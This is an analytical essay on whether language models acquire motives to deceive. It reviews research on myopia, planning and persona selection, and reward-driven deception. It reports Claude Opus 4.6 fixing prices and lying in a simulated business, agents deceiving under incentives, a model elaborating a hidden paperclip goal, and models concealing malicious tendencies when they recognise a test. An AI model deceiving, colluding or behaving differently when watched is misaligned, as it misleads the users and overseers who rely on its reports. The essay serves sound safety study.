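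Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, using the Pythia series from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of retraining a model that relied on pre-caching. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports a similar result from an earlier informal test at the company Conjecture. Researchers there trained four ordinary and four gradient-blocked transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned the training settings for each design separately. Blocking the gradients hurt performance only slightly at the smallest size and more as the models grew. The essay, most of whose text GPT-4 drafted under human direction, gives no figures and warns against treating the test as strong evidence. All of these models are very small by 2026 standards.

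Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, show more recognisable planning. When the model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, internal features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", become active before the line begins. When researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line ending in another rhyme, "habit". They also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The injected word also shaped the words before it, even when it spoiled the rhyme. For example, a line that had ended "the peaceful night", to rhyme with "light", now ended with "a lone white rabbit".

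This is planning, but we can learn little from it about the model's goals. Many poets choose the rhyme first and write towards it, so a good predictor of poets would do the same. To show that the model had a goal of its own, researchers would have to find it writing towards endings that the poet would not choose and that they had not planted themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further as an assistant, so the result does not show that text prediction alone produced the planning. The work on pre-caching does not address steering either. It measures how a model divides its effort between predictions, and the toy model shows that a system can divide its effort this way without biasing its output.

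### Deception by a predicted character

Base models can write characters who deceive. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David has secretly been pursuing the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference.

Under the varied-stakes test, if the story said that David was happy where he was, he would probably write Linda a warmer reference, and a good predictor's continuation would change to match. This would suggest that the text depends on David's payoffs. Testing whether the model also has a stake would require changing what the output brings about for the model while keeping David's situation the same. Reading more stories of this kind, however deceptive, can't answer that question.

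A model may describe a secret plan in the first person without having one. Marks and colleagues started the private reasoning of an earlier assistant, Claude Opus 4, with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to hide this goal, and then gave the user an ordinary answer. Making paperclips is a common example of a runaway goal in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged such a goal. More likely, the model filled in the kind of goal that an AI in a story would have.

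This weakens the evidence researchers can get from reading a model's reasoning. A schemer with a real plan and a predictor continuing a familiar story could write the same paragraph. To tell them apart, researchers again have to change the circumstances. If they replaced the opening words with neutral ones and the model stopped writing about paperclips, the goal would have come from the original opening.

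### When model-written text enters the training data

The case for premise 2 assumes that the training text exists independently of the model. This is no longer true when developers train a model on text that it or its predecessors wrote.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes how a model can influence later training data through people. A model finds a good way to explain a formula, many users learn the explanation, and it spreads to papers and blogs. The next model's training data then contain it. If the new model has the same internal computation that produced the explanation, training reinforces that computation because it now predicts the data well. Once this loop exists, ordinary training on text prediction is enough to sustain it, without anyone rewarding the model for influencing people.

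Such a loop can shift what models write even if each model reproduces its training data perfectly. Suppose half of all advisers' letters are soothing and half are warnings, and a model writes them in the same proportions. Its users publish the soothing letters twice as often, so two thirds of the published model-written letters are soothing. If the next training set is half published model-written letters and half human letters in the original proportions, 58% of its letters will be soothing. The figure rises to 62% after another round and eventually settles at about 64%. Readers' preferences select for soothing letters, much as developers would if they copied whichever simulator wrote the most soothing drafts, even though no model in the series gains from anyone's false belief.

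Model-written text also makes the prediction task less well defined. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that it is unclear what a model should output when it predicts itself. It also claims, from its author's experience, that larger models often recognise that they are generating text, because generated text gradually drifts from anything in the training data. A reader doubted this and asked for a reproducible case in a base model that nobody had steered towards doing so. Others replied that they had seen it too, but one was not free to share the outputs.

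Language models also learn from their training data what AI systems are like. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who increased the share of a model's pretraining data that described badly behaved AI systems. The assistant they later made from this model behaved worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect. One would expect this if the model was inferring which character to write.

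### Training on consequences

The larger change comes in post-training, the stage after text prediction that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs lead to a high reward.

Suppose developers take a model that predicts the adviser's letters and reward it whenever the owner signs. She signs after 20% of honest letters and 60% of false ones. If the model sends a false letter with probability q, its average reward is

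0.2(1 − q) + 0.6q = 0.2 + 0.4q,

which is highest when q is 1. The adviser himself may lie only a quarter of the time, but his habits no longer appear anywhere in the calculation. A false letter earns more because the owner believes it. Training of this kind favours systems that behave as though they had a reason to deceive her, whether or not they represent the reward as a goal. Premises 1 and 2 both fail.

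A model's own reasoning can become a means to an end in the same way. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* observed that such a model is no longer consequence-blind about its tokens. Each token becomes input for later computation, and training rewards the tokens that lead to a good result.

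Developers can keep some short-sightedness in reinforcement learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval. The system learns to do well at each step in isolation, while an overseer rates the step taking its long-term merits into account. They tested the method in three settings, including two-step tasks for language models and a grid world in which an agent could tamper with a sensor. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step plans that earned a high reward in ways the designers did not want. MONA prevented these plans, even without any means of detecting them.

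In the firm, this would mean asking an auditor to rate each letter when the model writes it, and never rewarding the model for the signature in spring. The model would then get no reward for using one letter to set up a later one. It would still gain from a letter that deceived the auditor immediately. It would also still choose letters to win approval instead of predicting them, so this restores some of the benefits of myopia without making the model a simulator again.

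### The Assistant and what may lie behind it

Even so, post-training may leave much of the simulator in place. Developers format a conversation as messages from a user alternating with replies from a character called the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's part. In Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues describe this as "pure roleplay" before post-training, and argue that the basic picture stays the same afterwards. On their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training mostly refines its conception of one of them, the Assistant.

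The best evidence for the persona account is a surprising side effect of training. When researchers train a model to insert security flaws into code, it may also start to say that it wants to harm people. The persona account explains this as an inference about character, because someone who sabotages code without being asked is more likely to be malicious. The same training examples don't have this broad effect if the user's request asks for insecure code.

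A flaw is stronger evidence of malice when the user didn't ask for it, as a calculation like the one for the unknown adviser shows. Suppose the model initially gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious Assistant would insert a flaw unprompted half the time, and an honest one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. One unprompted flaw then raises the probability of malice to about 34%. If the user asks for a flaw and both kinds of Assistant would comply equally often, the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat all post-training as this kind of update, but the example shows how training on a narrow task can change the kind of Assistant the model predicts.

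The same reasoning applies to small lies. If developers want the Assistant to keep its instructions confidential, they could train it to claim that it has none or to say that it can't disclose them. Marks and colleagues prefer the honest refusal, because training on the false answer should make the Assistant character more willing to lie.

It is less certain how much the persona account leaves out. Marks and colleagues describe several competing views of what lies behind the Assistant, and these views differ on where a motive to deceive could be.

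| Picture | What produces the Assistant | Where a deceptive motive could be |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A predictor with no goals of its own | In the Assistant |
| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | In the actor |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant has a part | In an implied author, or only in the direction of the plot |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses among characters | In the way it chooses |
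| Shoggoth | An alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask | In the model itself |

The argument about simulators applies best to the operating-system picture. If that picture is right, the model would have no reason to deceive, and users would only need to worry about the Assistant's character. On the shoggoth picture, the Assistant's honesty would guarantee nothing, because the agent behind it could stop playing the Assistant.

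Some observations count against a strong version of the shoggoth picture. Outside the conversation format, post-trained models still behave much like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without that format, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file. If the model contained a hidden agent with steady aims, those aims might have shown in its output.

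Other observations count against pure prediction. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide the Assistant's task. Heads meant solving a simple problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it gave a much higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model typically stayed near 50%.

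A faithful predictor should give a fair coin even odds, but the model's output follows the Assistant's preferences even while the user is the one writing. It therefore responds to the payoffs of someone other than the predicted author, as an accomplice's output would in the varied-stakes test. Marks and colleagues give several possible explanations. The model may have acquired preferences itself, it may have learned that events in these texts tend to turn out as the Assistant prefers, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes.

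An older experiment suggests a simpler explanation. In October 2022, Murphy and Megan entered a research contest with a set of prompts that told GPT-3 models to choose at random between two labelled sentences, one friendly and one abusive. Over 1,088 prompts, the base models gave the two labels nearly equal odds, while three of the four models with further training favoured the label of the friendly sentence. Murphy and Megan first took this to mean that the models' choice depended on what they would have to write next. They then realised that a label might become less likely simply because it appears next to abusive words, even if the model doesn't look ahead. The word "tails" might likewise become less likely when it appears next to a request to poison people. Exchanging heads and tails rules out a general preference for the word "heads", but not this association.

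They planned a follow-up that could help separate these explanations. Some prompts would require the model to repeat the chosen sentence in full, and others would require only its label. If a model avoided the abusive option more strongly when it would have to write the sentence out, this would be evidence that it was looking ahead.

Work on models' internal states gives the actor picture some support. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a method for estimating which words an internal state makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers compared a post-trained model with its base version and found that post-training gives these states the Assistant's point of view. Reactions such as safety concerns appear in them while the model is still reading the user's message. When the model plays some other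 character, its internal states mark the replies as fictional. When researchers make the model begin an answer that conflicts with its preferences, the word "BUT" appears in these states.

When a base model switches from writing as one character, David, to writing as another, Linda, no obvious standpoint persists through both. In a post-trained model, something like the Assistant continues while another character speaks. This makes it harder to dismiss a deceptive output as role-play, because the Assistant may be the one playing the role. But the Assistant could itself be a character that the model predicts, with no further agent behind it.

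The router picture also allows deception in which no character lies. In a thought experiment by Marks and colleagues, a base model has learned to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know, but the user would get the same misleading answer that a lying Alice would give. Evaluators who checked each character's honesty would find nothing wrong with Bob, so they would have to ask why the system chose him.

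Marks and colleagues are unsure which picture is right and whether it will stay right. The persona account works best if post-training mainly brings out abilities that a model already has, and the evidence on this is mixed. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn new kinds of encryption after their initial training, and another in which small models learned to solve hard chess puzzles, apparently from scratch. More reinforcement learning would leave more room for goals that belong to no character. They add that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that they did not notice the persona account becoming less useful, though this is only an impression.

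### Agents that lie for an advantage

The difference between the model and its character matters less when the system acts for itself. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit. The model agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. In the adviser example, one could separate the effects of his letter from those of the simulator's output. Claude, however, was sending its own messages rather than predicting another manager's letters. The simulated agent and the system that sends the message have the same stakes, as they did when a program posted the adviser's predicted letters to the owner and fed back her replies.

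*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares agents instructed to deceive with agents given only an incentive. Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived often when instructed but much less otherwise, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained highly deceptive without instruction. But the prompt describes the incentive, so a predicted character would respond to it too. The result shows that a system will deceive for an advantage, but not whether the advantage matters to anything beyond the character.

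The paper also reports that the other party's initial trust had little effect on how often the agents lied, although it strongly affected whether the lies succeeded. The adviser in the earlier example stopped lying once the chance of discovery passed 60%. An agent that weighed its chances the same way would normally lie less to a suspicious listener, unless a failed lie would do it very little harm. These agents may therefore be following a rough idea of what someone in their position would say, rather than calculating whether each lie will work.

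*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) finds that an agent's internal states indicate, well before the decisive act, whether it will behave honestly or deceptively, and that the difference becomes easier to detect as the task proceeds. Changing these states shifts the agent towards honesty. These findings could help someone prevent a lie, but they don't identify the motive, because a simulator working out a dishonest character's next move would also represent the lie before writing it.

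Some models may also notice that they are being tested. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports internal signs of this recognition, such as the words "fake" and "fictional". Removing these signs sometimes revealed malicious tendencies that the model had otherwise concealed. Anyone who applies the varied-stakes test to a current assistant therefore has to check that its answers don't depend on recognising the test.

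Retraining offers another way to apply that test, since it changes the consequences of the system's outputs. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that fine-tuning on answers selected for honesty significantly reduced deception by agents that had only an incentive to deceive, while training that favoured the company's interests did not significantly increase it. If the lies came from an aim that training could not change, honesty training should have had less effect. But the experiment covered only a few models with a modest number of runs, and a model that had learned to hide its aim during training could have shown the same improvement.
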